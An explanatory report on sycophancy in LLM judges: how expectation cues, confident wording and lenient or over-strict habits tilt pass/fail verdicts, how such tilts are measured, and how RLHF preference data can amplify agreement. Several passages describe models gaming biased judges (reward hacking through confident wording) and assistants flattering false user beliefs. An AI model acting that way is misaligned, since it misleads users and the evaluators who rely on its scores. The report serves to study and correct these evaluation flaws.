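# Sycophancy in LLM judges: how rubric framing and confident answers tilt verdicts

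## How an LLM judge reaches a verdict and how a tilt is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades another model's output, often with just a PASS or FAIL. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because simple programs can't check much of what models now write. Sycophancy in an LLM judge is a tilt in its verdicts towards what someone seems to want or seems sure of. The judge may pass a wrong answer because its instructions hint that the answer is right, or because the answer is worded confidently.

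### What the judge reads and returns

The candidate answer is the text being graded. It may be a paragraph, a piece of code, or the record of a run by an agent, a model that acts through software tools. The judge prompt is everything else the judge reads. *JudgeStealer* (2026) says it usually contains the user's question, the grading criteria, and sometimes extra context such as a reference answer. The written criteria are called the rubric. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a very short sample prompt that tells the model to act as an expert evaluator, gives it a question and a response, and asks for reasoning followed by a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

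The model receives the prompt and candidate answer as one text. It writes its response piece by piece, and a program called a parser extracts the verdict. The facts of the case are not kept separate from passing remarks in the instructions or the candidate's tone, so any of these can affect the next word. The parser can also affect which verdict is recorded. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) treat the judge as a measuring instrument whose readings depend on every step from prompt to parser. They report that in their experiment with debating judges, the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict.

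Some judges, such as reward models, take no rubric. Developers train a reward model on preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers people chose, and the model then scores an answer directly as a number. Its criteria come from the training data, so rewording a rubric can't tilt it, though an answer's style can still affect the score.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) distinguishes two common forms of LLM judging. In preference evaluation, the judge sees several answers together and picks the best one, which produces a win rate. In accuracy evaluation, it grades each answer alone against a rubric or an answer key, which produces a pass rate. When two answers are nearly equal, a very small cue can change which one the judge prefers. For example, Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of their stronger judges, changed 14.7% of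 its verdicts on a set of adversarial pairs when they reversed the order of the two answers. In pass/fail grading there is no rival answer, so a cue changes the verdict only if it moves the judge's assessment of that one answer across the pass threshold. The rubric sets this threshold, or the judge does if the rubric is vague. An experiment with pairs can therefore show that a judge responds to a cue, but it doesn't directly estimate how many points a pass rate would move.

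It also matters whether the judge has a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends one for factual tasks on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds that a good reference reduces variance and discourages a preference for long-winded answers. In the clearest case, *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave their judges trivia questions, short reference answers and the replies of nine other models, and told them to respond with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Many of these judges, now outdated, still sometimes marked an answer incorrect when it matched a reference word for word. Other tasks leave far more to the judge. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge scores a student's mathematical solution against a reference, and has to decide whether each step is valid and how many marks to deduct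 for a missing step. Without a reference, the judge must work out the right answer itself, and if it can't, how the answer sounds is one of the few things it can still use to reach a verdict.

### Where the verdicts go

LLM judges are most familiar from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models. Fiedler observes that researchers commonly report raw judge outputs without correction or confidence intervals. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly argues that most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb, although judges both pass wrong answers and fail right ones often enough to matter.

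Judges also grade models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an automated behavioral audit among its pre-deployment evaluations. A third-party summary of the method, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, describes 2,300 sessions in which an investigator model probes the model under test and a separate judge model scores its behavior, on roughly 30 dimensions in all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because graders, policies and datasets change over time.

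The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), having an LLM judge score answers against a rubric has become a standard way to train on tasks without checkable answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the practice from Constitutional AI, which guided training with one fixed list of principles, to rubrics written for individual prompts in medicine, science and agent work.

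A tilt does more harm here than in a benchmark, because the model under training adapts to it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

score = true reward + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores tends to average out over many answers, but bias doesn't. If confident wording raises the score slightly each time, training will tend to produce more confident wording, whether or not the answers improve. *Rubric Dropout* found the general pattern by having a second, stronger judge grade its model's answers throughout training. The model was learning to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers.

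### Bias and error

A judge that passes a wrong answer may have yielded to a cue, or it may simply not know any better. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give this distinction a precise form. Let *I* be the instruction that the candidate received, *R* the candidate answer and *C* the context in which the judge sees it. Let *Q* be the quality of the answer for the task. An ideal judge *J* would depend on quality alone. For a single answer, their formula comes to this:

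J(I, R, C) = f(Q(I, R))

Actual judges behave more like this:

J(I, R, C) = f(Q(I, R), Z, C)

Here *Z* stands for features of the answer that are irrelevant to the task, such as tone, length or formatting. A judge is biased when changes in *Z* or *C* systematically change its verdict while *Q* stays fixed. It makes an error when it fails to estimate *Q* because it lacks knowledge or reasoning. One of their examples of error is a response which states that the square root of 36 is 7, because 7 times 7 is 36. A judge that prefers this response to the correct one has missed the arithmetic mistake, and neutral wording would not help.

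Their example of an overconfident answer is "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." A judge that passes this may be biased or may be unable to compare decimals, and one verdict doesn't show which. To find out, one can remove "undoubtedly" and ask again. If the answer still passes, the judge has a problem with decimals.

Some of the context is supposed to change the verdict. An instruction to fail any answer without units changes what counts as quality, so a judge that follows it is working correctly. The problem is an expectation cue, which is wording in the judge prompt that states or implies which verdict is right, likely or wanted, such as a note that the answer comes from the best available model. Confidence language is wording that shows how sure the speaker is without changing what is claimed. On a trivia question, it belongs to *Z*. But if the rubric rewards an honest account of uncertainty,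 as one for medical advice might well do, then an unfounded "certainly" is a fault in the answer, and a judge that responds to it is measuring *Q*.

Bias and error also reinforce each other. A judge that clearly knows the right answer has less need for other signals, so the same cue should distort verdicts most on questions near the limit of the judge's ability. A tilt measured on easy questions may therefore be a poor predictor of the tilt on hard ones.

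### Three things that go by the name of sycophancy

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several habits of a judge. JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, helps distinguish them by testing each under its own name.

A judge may defer to its prompt. The closest test of this in JudgeBiasBench is "bandwagon bias", in which the experimenters add a statement that most people prefer the worse answer. Both answers stay the same, so only *C* changes in the formula. A judge may also favor an answer because it sounds confident, which the benchmark calls "assertiveness bias". This changes *Z*. The benchmark uses "sycophancy bias" to mean a preference for answers that agree with or flatter the user. In its example, the user believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9, and the judge prefers a reply that says "You are absolutely correct" to one that corrects the mistake.

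This report examines how LLM judges defer to the prompt and favor confident answers, which can tilt a verdict even when no user has voiced an opinion. The preference for agreeable answers is relevant to the causes. If people reward agreement when they choose between answers, a model trained on their choices may pick up the habit, and that model may later serve as a judge.

### The paired experiment

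A tilt is a change in the verdict when quality stays the same, so it can be measured by changing only the suspected cue. The experimenter collects the judge's verdict on an item whose correct verdict is known, changes the cue, and collects the verdict again. For an expectation cue, the change is a sentence in the judge prompt, and the candidate answer stays the same. Testing confidence language requires changing the answer itself, which makes it harder to be sure that its quality hasn't changed too. For example, deleting "I think" may also remove a qualification that made the answer true.

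To deal with this, Zhou and colleagues had one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rewrite the answers and a stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, re-examine the rewritten pairs. They kept only the pairs on which the stronger model still agreed with the original human preference, which left 351 of the 500 sampled for assertiveness. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is itself an LLM judge, so the filter may have removed some pairs because the confident wording swayed its verdict, and a test of confidence should include those pairs. The rewriting also made the better answer sound less confident and the worse one more confident, so the test measures only the combined effect of the two changes.

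A harmful flip is a correct verdict that becomes wrong when the cue is added. The benchmark's main measure, the Bias Sensitivity Rate, is the share of originally correct verdicts that flip this way. Starting from correct verdicts excludes most ordinary errors, since the judge has already shown it can get the item right. Zhou and colleagues fault CALM, an earlier benchmark, for checking only whether a judge's verdict stayed the same, without a label for the correct verdict.

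A rate of harmful flips is not yet proof of a tilt. Judges often give different verdicts on two runs of the same prompt, and some of those changes will turn right verdicts into wrong ones. Chance, however, also turns wrong verdicts into right ones. So Zhou and colleagues count flips both ways and apply McNemar's test, which ignores all the items whose verdict did not change. With *b* harmful flips and *c* flips from wrong to right, the statistic is

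(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 would turn up less than one time in twenty if flips in the two directions were equally likely. Suppose that 52 verdicts change. If 30 changes are harmful and 22 helpful, the statistic is 0.9, which is what noise looks like. If 50 are harmful and 2 helpful, it is 42. Most of the judges in JudgeBiasBench showed a lopsided pattern.

With a pass/fail judge, counting flips from FAIL to PASS and from PASS to FAIL, as well as helpful and harmful flips, can help reveal a push towards one verdict. A cue that pushes every verdict towards PASS will correct some verdicts where the judge had wrongly failed a correct answer. These corrections count as helpful flips and can hide the push if one looks only at whether verdicts are right or wrong.

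### What a tilt does to a pass rate

Two numbers describe a pass/fail judge. The true pass rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it passes. The false pass rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work with the same quantities under the names sensitivity, which is the true pass rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false pass rate. If a share *p* of the answers is in fact correct, the judge will on average pass a share

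q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

If 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, *p* is 0.60. A judge with a true pass rate of 0.95 and a false pass rate of 0.30 passes 570 of the correct answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones, so *q* is 0.69. The judge is right on 85% of the items, but the score is nine points too high because most of its mistakes are wrong answers that it passed. Thakur and colleagues found this in practice, where judges with high percent agreement with humans could still give scores 10 to 20 points away from the human ones.

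Suppose the candidate model adopts a more confident tone and changes nothing else, and the false pass rate rises to 0.50 while the true pass rate stays the same. The judge now passes 200 wrong answers instead of 120, and *q* rises eight points to 0.77, although the answers are no more accurate. If no verdict has moved the other way, there are 80 harmful flips among the 850 originally correct verdicts, or 9.4%. To gain the same eight points at the original true and false pass rates, the candidate would have had to raise its accuracy from 60% to about 72%.

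Weaker candidates gain more from a rise in the false pass rate because it affects only wrong answers. The same rise that adds eight points to the pass rate at 60% accuracy adds sixteen at 20% and two at 90%. It also shrinks the gap between two candidates' pass rates, which equals the difference in their accuracy multiplied by TPR − FPR. If their accuracy differs by 20 points, their pass rates differ by 13 points under the original judge and 9 under the tilted one. Lee and colleagues show how to run the formula backwards to correct a reported pass rate, if someone has measured the judge's two rates on human-labelled answers.

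The pass rate can also stay the same while the judge gets worse. Suppose a cue raises the false pass rate from 0.30 to 0.45 and lowers the true pass rate from 0.95 to 0.85. The judge now passes 510 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, so *q* is still 0.69. It passes 50% more wrong answers than before and fails three times as many correct ones, but an experiment that recorded only the pass rate would show no effect.

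## Which way judges lean when nothing pushes them

The effect of an expectation cue or a confident tone depends on how the judge already tends to rule. If a judge passes three quarters of wrong answers under an ordinary prompt, a cue that favors PASS can raise its false pass rate by at most 25 percentage points. The cue can shift the verdicts of a judge that fails many correct answers much further. Here, a judge leans towards PASS if the share of wrong answers it passes is larger than the share of correct answers it fails.

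### Fourteen judges that passed almost everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that judges lean towards PASS. The study used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. For each program, a model wrote a corrected version and comments tied to line numbers, and a judge then classified each comment as valid or invalid. Fourteen models served as judges, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human experts labelled the comments from six models and found 86.5% to 95.4% of them valid, depending on the model.

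Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this pattern agreeableness bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but passed the fewest valid ones, 83.8%.

This bias is hard to see in overall scores because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge with a true pass rate of 0.96 and a false pass rate of 0.75 would report a pass rate of 94.4% when 92.5% of the comments are valid, which looks like a good estimate. But the same judge would report 85.5% for a candidate that is right half the time. The largest single error in the study was an underestimate, with one judge putting Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2% when human experts put it at 92.8%.

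The judge prompt was ordinary but contained hints about whether the comments were valid. It attributed them to a teaching assistant, and its worked example began with a valid comment, though it also included a warning that comments might be invalid. Jain and colleagues did not test whether these details affected the verdicts.

### Votes, vetoes and a statistical correction

A common remedy is to take the majority verdict of several judges, which helps only if they make different mistakes. These judges mostly made the same ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all fourteen judges, only 2% were caught by all fourteen, and a majority vote caught 19.2%. Yang and colleagues found the same problem in juries made up of copies of one model. They estimated the correlation between votes at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models.

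Missing verdicts made the majority vote less accurate. The judges left 9.7% of the comments without a usable verdict, often because they returned the wrong format. With these gaps, the majority's worst error in estimating a model's share of valid comments was 14.8 points. It fell to 4.8 points after the researchers repaired most of the gaps.

Jain and colleagues got better results from a minority veto, which fails a comment if at least four of the fourteen judges fail it. Its worst error in estimating a pass rate was 2.8 points, and missing votes hardly affected it because they don't count as vetoes. But it caught only 30.9% of the invalid comments, so it is much better at estimating a pass rate than at sorting individual comments. Choosing four as the threshold also required human labels.

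Their second correction applies the pass-rate formula from the previous section to every pair of candidate and judge. Fourteen candidates and fourteen judges give 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns, which are the accuracy of each candidate and the two rates of each judge. A regression estimates the unknowns by finding the values that best reproduce the observed pass rates. The pass rates alone aren't enough, because a high one can come from an accurate candidate or a lenient judge, and without any human labels the worst error was 15.8 points. The regression therefore penalizes departures from the values that humans have measured, with the heaviest penalty on the rate at which judges catch invalid comments. It matched the veto with labels for one candidate, and with labels for five, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

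This method assumes that a judge's two rates are the same for every candidate, and a tilt breaks that assumption. If a new candidate writes more confidently than the labelled ones and the judge therefore passes more of its wrong answers, the regression will overestimate the candidate's accuracy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* partly addresses this with a version of its correction that lets the two rates differ between kinds of output.

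### A model of leniency

Thakur and colleagues had already proposed a simple model of the lean in 2024, based on their trivia judges. With probability P_c, the judge applies the criteria and reaches the right verdict. Otherwise it ignores the answer and passes it with a fixed probability P₊. A correct answer can pass in either way, but a wrong one can pass only in the second:

TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P₊

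FPR = (1 − P_c) × P₊

Subtracting the second line from the first gives P_c, and the second line then gives P₊:

P_c = TPR − FPR

P₊ = FPR / (1 − P_c)

Anyone with human labels can therefore estimate both. The estimates for GPT-4 Turbo were 0.87 and 0.69, which give a true pass rate of 0.96 and a false pass rate of 0.09. For Llama-2 70B they were 0.66 and 0.99, so this judge passed nearly everything when it wasn't applying the criteria. Ten of the eleven judges had a P₊ of at least 0.69, and the exception was JudgeLM, a small model built for judging, at 0.19. All of these models are outdated, but the formulas work for any judge.

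A P₊ above 0.5 is a lean towards PASS as defined above. P₊ is also the candidate accuracy at which the judge's score is right on average. The reported pass rate is too high for candidates below that accuracy and too low for those above it. Lee and colleagues give an example where the crossover is at 75%. A lenient judge can therefore underrate a strong candidate, as GPT-4 Turbo did with four of the five models that humans scored above 70%.

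The model's weak point is its assumption that judges guess. The model has two parameters and is fitted to two rates per judge, so it fits any such judge exactly, and a good fit is no evidence of guessing. In the paper's error analysis, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. That looks more like a looser standard for vague answers than like guessing.

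### Models that prefer "no"

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether language models do the same, using about 38,000 question variants on five models, including GPT-4o. The questions came from nine tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version offered two options, such as whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

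The models did not show the human habit. In English, the plain yes/no version produced 31% to 203% more answers against the first option than the neutral version. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. Braun concludes that in English the models favor the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option. But Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of neutral choices for the second option. Compared with the first option, "no" became less common in all five models. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times in the neutral English version and gave the equivalent "no" 1,476 times. The English counts therefore fit a lean towards rejecting the suggested description better than a lean towards the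 word "no". Some of the shift may also come from the neutral version, which always listed the options in the same order. Either lean would push a judge that has to answer "Is this correct?" with yes or no towards FAIL.

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, checked whether four models knew the answers to a set of questions, then asked the questions both in a yes/no form and as a choice between two written-out options. The models leaned more towards the negative answer in the yes/no form. This effect was most consistent on questions where the model lacked the knowledge, appearing in 86% of the combinations of model and dataset. Relevant background text reduced the effect, as did an "I don't know" option in most cases. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models leaned towards "no", and separately towards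 negative judgments, when they classified the sentiment of texts.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that models pass an answer when uncertain, while Song and colleagues conclude that they answer "no". Thakur's judges had a reference answer to compare with, and Song's models mostly had to rely on memory, but no experiment here shows that this explains the difference.

### Judges that reject correct work

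The strongest recent evidence of a lean towards FAIL comes from code review. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on 114 pairs of short modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. In each pair, one module passed a simulation test and the other failed it. A judge saw the specification and one module at a time, and couldn't run anything. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. Eleven of them passed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones, while Llama 3.3 70B passed 26.3%. The judges often misapplied the rules of Verilog or invented requirements that weren't in the specification.

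Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found that six recent models leaned the same way on short Python and Java programs. When asked only for a verdict, they rejected 10.6% of the correct programs and passed 1.0% of the faulty ones. But many of the "correct" programs turned out to have real defects, and with corrected labels the rejection rate for correct programs fell to 3.7%. That rate was higher when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. The label check concentrated on programs that a judge had rejected, so it was less likely to find faulty programs that every judge had passed. Mahmud's labels had the opposite error. Six of the original 120 "faulty" modules were not faulty, and they accounted for half of the apparent misses.

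Judges also over-reject outside of coding tasks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements and a set of reviews. Given only the recommendation and the reviews, the judges caught 99% of the bad recommendations but also rejected 39% of the good ones. However, the researchers had told the judges in the prompt that the assistant was sometimes wrong.

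The table puts the studies on one scale by working out P₊ from the two rates.

| Study and judge | Work graded | Share correct | True pass rate | False pass rate | P₊ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, typical judge | Comments on student code | 92% | 96% | 75% | 0.95 |
| Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Trivia answers | 70% | 96% | 9% | 0.69 |
| Farrag, six models, corrected labels | Short programs | 36% | 96% | 1% | 0.21 |
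| Mahmud, twelve models | Hardware modules | 50% | 76% | 4% | 0.15 |
| Chen and colleagues, five models | Recommendations | 50% | 61% | 1% | 0.03 |

The newer studies are nearer the bottom, but some still find lenient judges. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate a computer, wrong passes outnumber wrong fails three to one, partly because the judges rely on the agent's own report of its run. In *SLMJury* (2026), wrong passes make up 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best small judges.

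### What might decide the direction

Which way a judge leans depends partly on the model. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports leniency rates on near-agreement items that range from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, although the judge designs differed little in overall accuracy. But the same model can lean differently in different studies. GPT-4.1 judged both the student-code comments and the hardware modules. In the first study, it must have passed at least 46% of the invalid comments, since no judge caught more than 53.5%. In the second, it passed 1.8% of the faulty modules and rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. The prompts also differed, and Mahmud's included a warning not to assume that valid syntax meant correct code.

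Which way judges lean depends partly on the task. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) ran 17 models on two computer-science exams with a neutral prompt. On one exam, 15 of them marked too generously, while on the other the errors went both ways. Leniency also depends on the kind of mistake being judged. For 42 of the hardware designs, Mahmud compared real bugs from code-writing models with artificial ones made by changing a single operator. The judges missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones, while their rejection of correct modules hardly changed. A test set full of artificial errors can therefore make a judge look stricter than it will be in use.

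The answer format can also change how judges lean. Mahmud's default format put the verdict before the reason. Asking three weaker judges for a step-by-step check before the verdict raised their accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly because they rejected fewer correct modules. Just moving the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average, and asking for the check after the verdict did not improve it. Song and colleagues, by contrast, found that step-by-step reasoning usually strengthened the lean towards "no". *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that grading many criteria in one response made a small judge more permissive but had much less effect on a larger one.

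Chen and colleagues ran the best test of how the difficulty of checking affects verdicts. In one condition, the reviews did not name the restaurant, so the judges couldn't verify that the evidence supported the recommendation, and they often wrongly rejected it. Adding the name to each review reduced false rejections from 58% to 25% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 37% to 5% for Gemma 3 27B. About 60% of the false rejections without the names cited the missing link, and none did once the names were added. It is less clear what happens when checking is possible but laborious, because the evidence in this experiment was always short and in view.

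The share of correct items is the explanation with the least direct evidence. In the table, P₊ is highest in the two studies where most of the work was correct. A judge that sees one item at a time can't know that share, so the cause may be the items themselves. A good model's mistakes may be ones that similar models also overlook. Judges that see many items together could react to the share itself. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders and accepted 73.0% of those that followed a rejection, compared with 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. None of the five studies in the table changed the share of correct items while keeping the judge, the prompt and the kind of mistake the same.

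## What human preference data reward: agreement and confidence

Training can also bias a judge. Most LLM judges are general-purpose assistants with a grading prompt, and developers commonly train such assistants on preference data, which records people's choices between answers. A judge's tendency to favor agreement or confidence could therefore come from those choices.

### How choices become scores

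The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on people's choices, then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The usual formula for linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded choices as closely as possible. The records show only which answer won, not why, so anything that regularly helps an answer win will raise its score, whether it is accuracy, clear writing or agreement with the user.

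Preference data can affect a verdict in two ways. If a developer uses the reward model itself as the judge, any bias in its scores directly biases the verdicts. If a developer instead prompts the RLHF-trained assistant to grade, a bias it learned in training affects the verdicts only if it carries over from answering a user to judging someone else's answer.

### What predicts a human choice

The first large analysis of what such data reward came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a dataset in which Anthropic recorded crowdworkers' choices between replies from an assistant. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, or closer to the user's stated or implied beliefs. A feature counted as +1 if answer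 A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is a feature's value, each α is that feature's weight, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The Bayesian regression started from the assumption that each weight was probably near zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, and the data then moved the weights away from zero.

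The regression on these simple features predicted 71.3% of the choices on pairs it had not seen, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%). No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so an answer that agrees with a false belief gains on one feature and loses on another.

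Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive replies that agreed with them, using a preference model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. They compared these replies with truthful ones. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

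These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves. They compared answers to someone else's message, so their position was much closer to a judge's than to a user's. Some of their wrong choices were probably just mistakes, though the preference model had also selected the false answers for being convincing.

The experiments also show that context can change a reward model's verdicts. A reward model takes no rubric, but it reads the conversation as well as the answer. When Sharma and colleagues started the conversation with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's promise to comply, the same reward model picked less sycophantic answers.

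### Checking whether the agreement was warranted

The belief-matching feature doesn't record whether the user's belief is correct. If a user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, a good answer agrees. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built a grader to separate this kind of agreement from agreement with a claim that needs correcting.

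The grader is an LLM judge, by default Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It labels each claim the user makes as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, based on religion or values, or unverifiable. It then rates the reply's agreeableness on a seven-point scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The label and rating are combined to flag inappropriate agreement, where a reply fails to challenge a claim when it should. The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items, and the agreed labels of five experts on 93% of another 99.

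The researchers applied it to three datasets:

- HH-RLHF is the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used.
- Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users of an open website, who usually compare answers from two different models.
- Community Alignment contains choices among four answers by annotators in five countries, and its designers wanted to capture diverse values.

They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. They split the four-way choices into pairs so that all three datasets could be compared. Their main measure, the margin, is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column of the table shows the margin calculated the same way for the inappropriate agreement flag.

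| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin | Margin for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | +2.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | +2.0% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | +0.1% |

On average, people slightly preferred the more agreeable answer, but a tie was the most common result in all three datasets. Preferred answers were only slightly more likely to contain inappropriate agreement. They were also less likely to push back against a correct claim, by 4.1 points in Chatbot Arena, 2.5 in HH-RLHF and 0.7 in Community Alignment. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of wrong corrections.

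The margins vary widely with the kind of claim and the user's attitude. On valid factual claims, where agreement is the right response, they were +14.5% in HH-RLHF, +14.2% in Chatbot Arena and +4.1% in Community Alignment. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, they were +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment. When Chatbot Arena users held a false belief but invited criticism, the preferred answer tended to be less agreeable, with a margin of −3.5%. When the claim was contested and the user was defensive or wanted validation, the margin was +18.8%.

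This narrows the older claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right, and that on wrong claims even its direction depended on the dataset. If people simply rewarded flattery, the preference should be clearest where the user is wrong. They suggest that the way each project asked for judgments mattered, since voting for a favorite chatbot is a different task from annotating for a study of values. However, the datasets also contain different claims and different users, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions. Even in Community Alignment, annotators in the United States preferred agreement on invalid factual claims by a margin of +10.1%, though this rests on only 375 pairs.

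The two studies also measure different things. Sharma and colleagues held truthfulness and the other features constant when they estimated the effect of agreement, while the 2026 margins are simple differences. When a user's claim is false, the answer that agrees with it is usually less truthful. A margin near zero could then mean that people didn't care about agreement, or that they liked agreement and truth about equally, so the two preferences cancelled out. A reward model trained on such data could still learn to reward agreement.

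Grader errors are another reason to treat the small margins with care. Two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, regraded many of the same pairs, and every overall margin stayed positive. But when asked which reply was more agreeable, or whether the two tied, any two of the three graders gave the same answer in only 54% to 61% of pairs. Random errors pull a margin towards zero, so the real preferences may be somewhat stronger than the table shows.

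Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement in general earns reward. Whether this happens depends on how well the model learns to tell warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement, which an audit of the labels can't show.

### When optimization raises agreement

A slight tilt in a reward model can have a large effect on the assistant, a small one, or none. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions mathematically. They assume that training raises the reward as far as possible while keeping the new model close to the original, or base, model. A number β sets how hard training pushes towards high reward. For a given request, the ideal result is

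new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

followed by a rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Their first theorem follows from this. Any behavior becomes more common if, among the base model's answers, it goes together with a high value of e^(β × reward), and less common if it goes together with a low value.

For a behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't, the result is easy to calculate. Suppose the user holds a false belief and the base model agrees with it in a share *p* of its answers. Let M₁ be the average of e^(β × reward) over the agreeing answers, and M₀ the average over the correcting ones. Then

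change in agreement = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

The table shows this for a base model that agrees 30% of the time. The rewards are invented, and the last two rows are modeled on a counterexample in the paper.

| Reward for agreeing | Reward for correcting | β | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 54% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| 1 | 0 for nine answers in ten, 3 for the tenth | 0.5 | 34% |
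| 1 | 0 for nine answers in ten, 3 for the tenth | 2 | 7% |

In the first two rows, training moves agreement in the direction the reward favors. The last two rows use the same reward model but get opposite results. Corrections have an average reward of 0.3, which is lower than the average for agreement, so weak optimization makes agreement more common. But one correction in ten is excellent and gets a reward of 3. Strong optimization concentrates on the highest rewards, which all belong to corrections, and agreement almost disappears. The second theorem shows that only the average rewards matter if β is small enough. The third gives a similar rule for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes *N* answers and the reward model picks one. A larger *N* gives more weight to the highest rewards.

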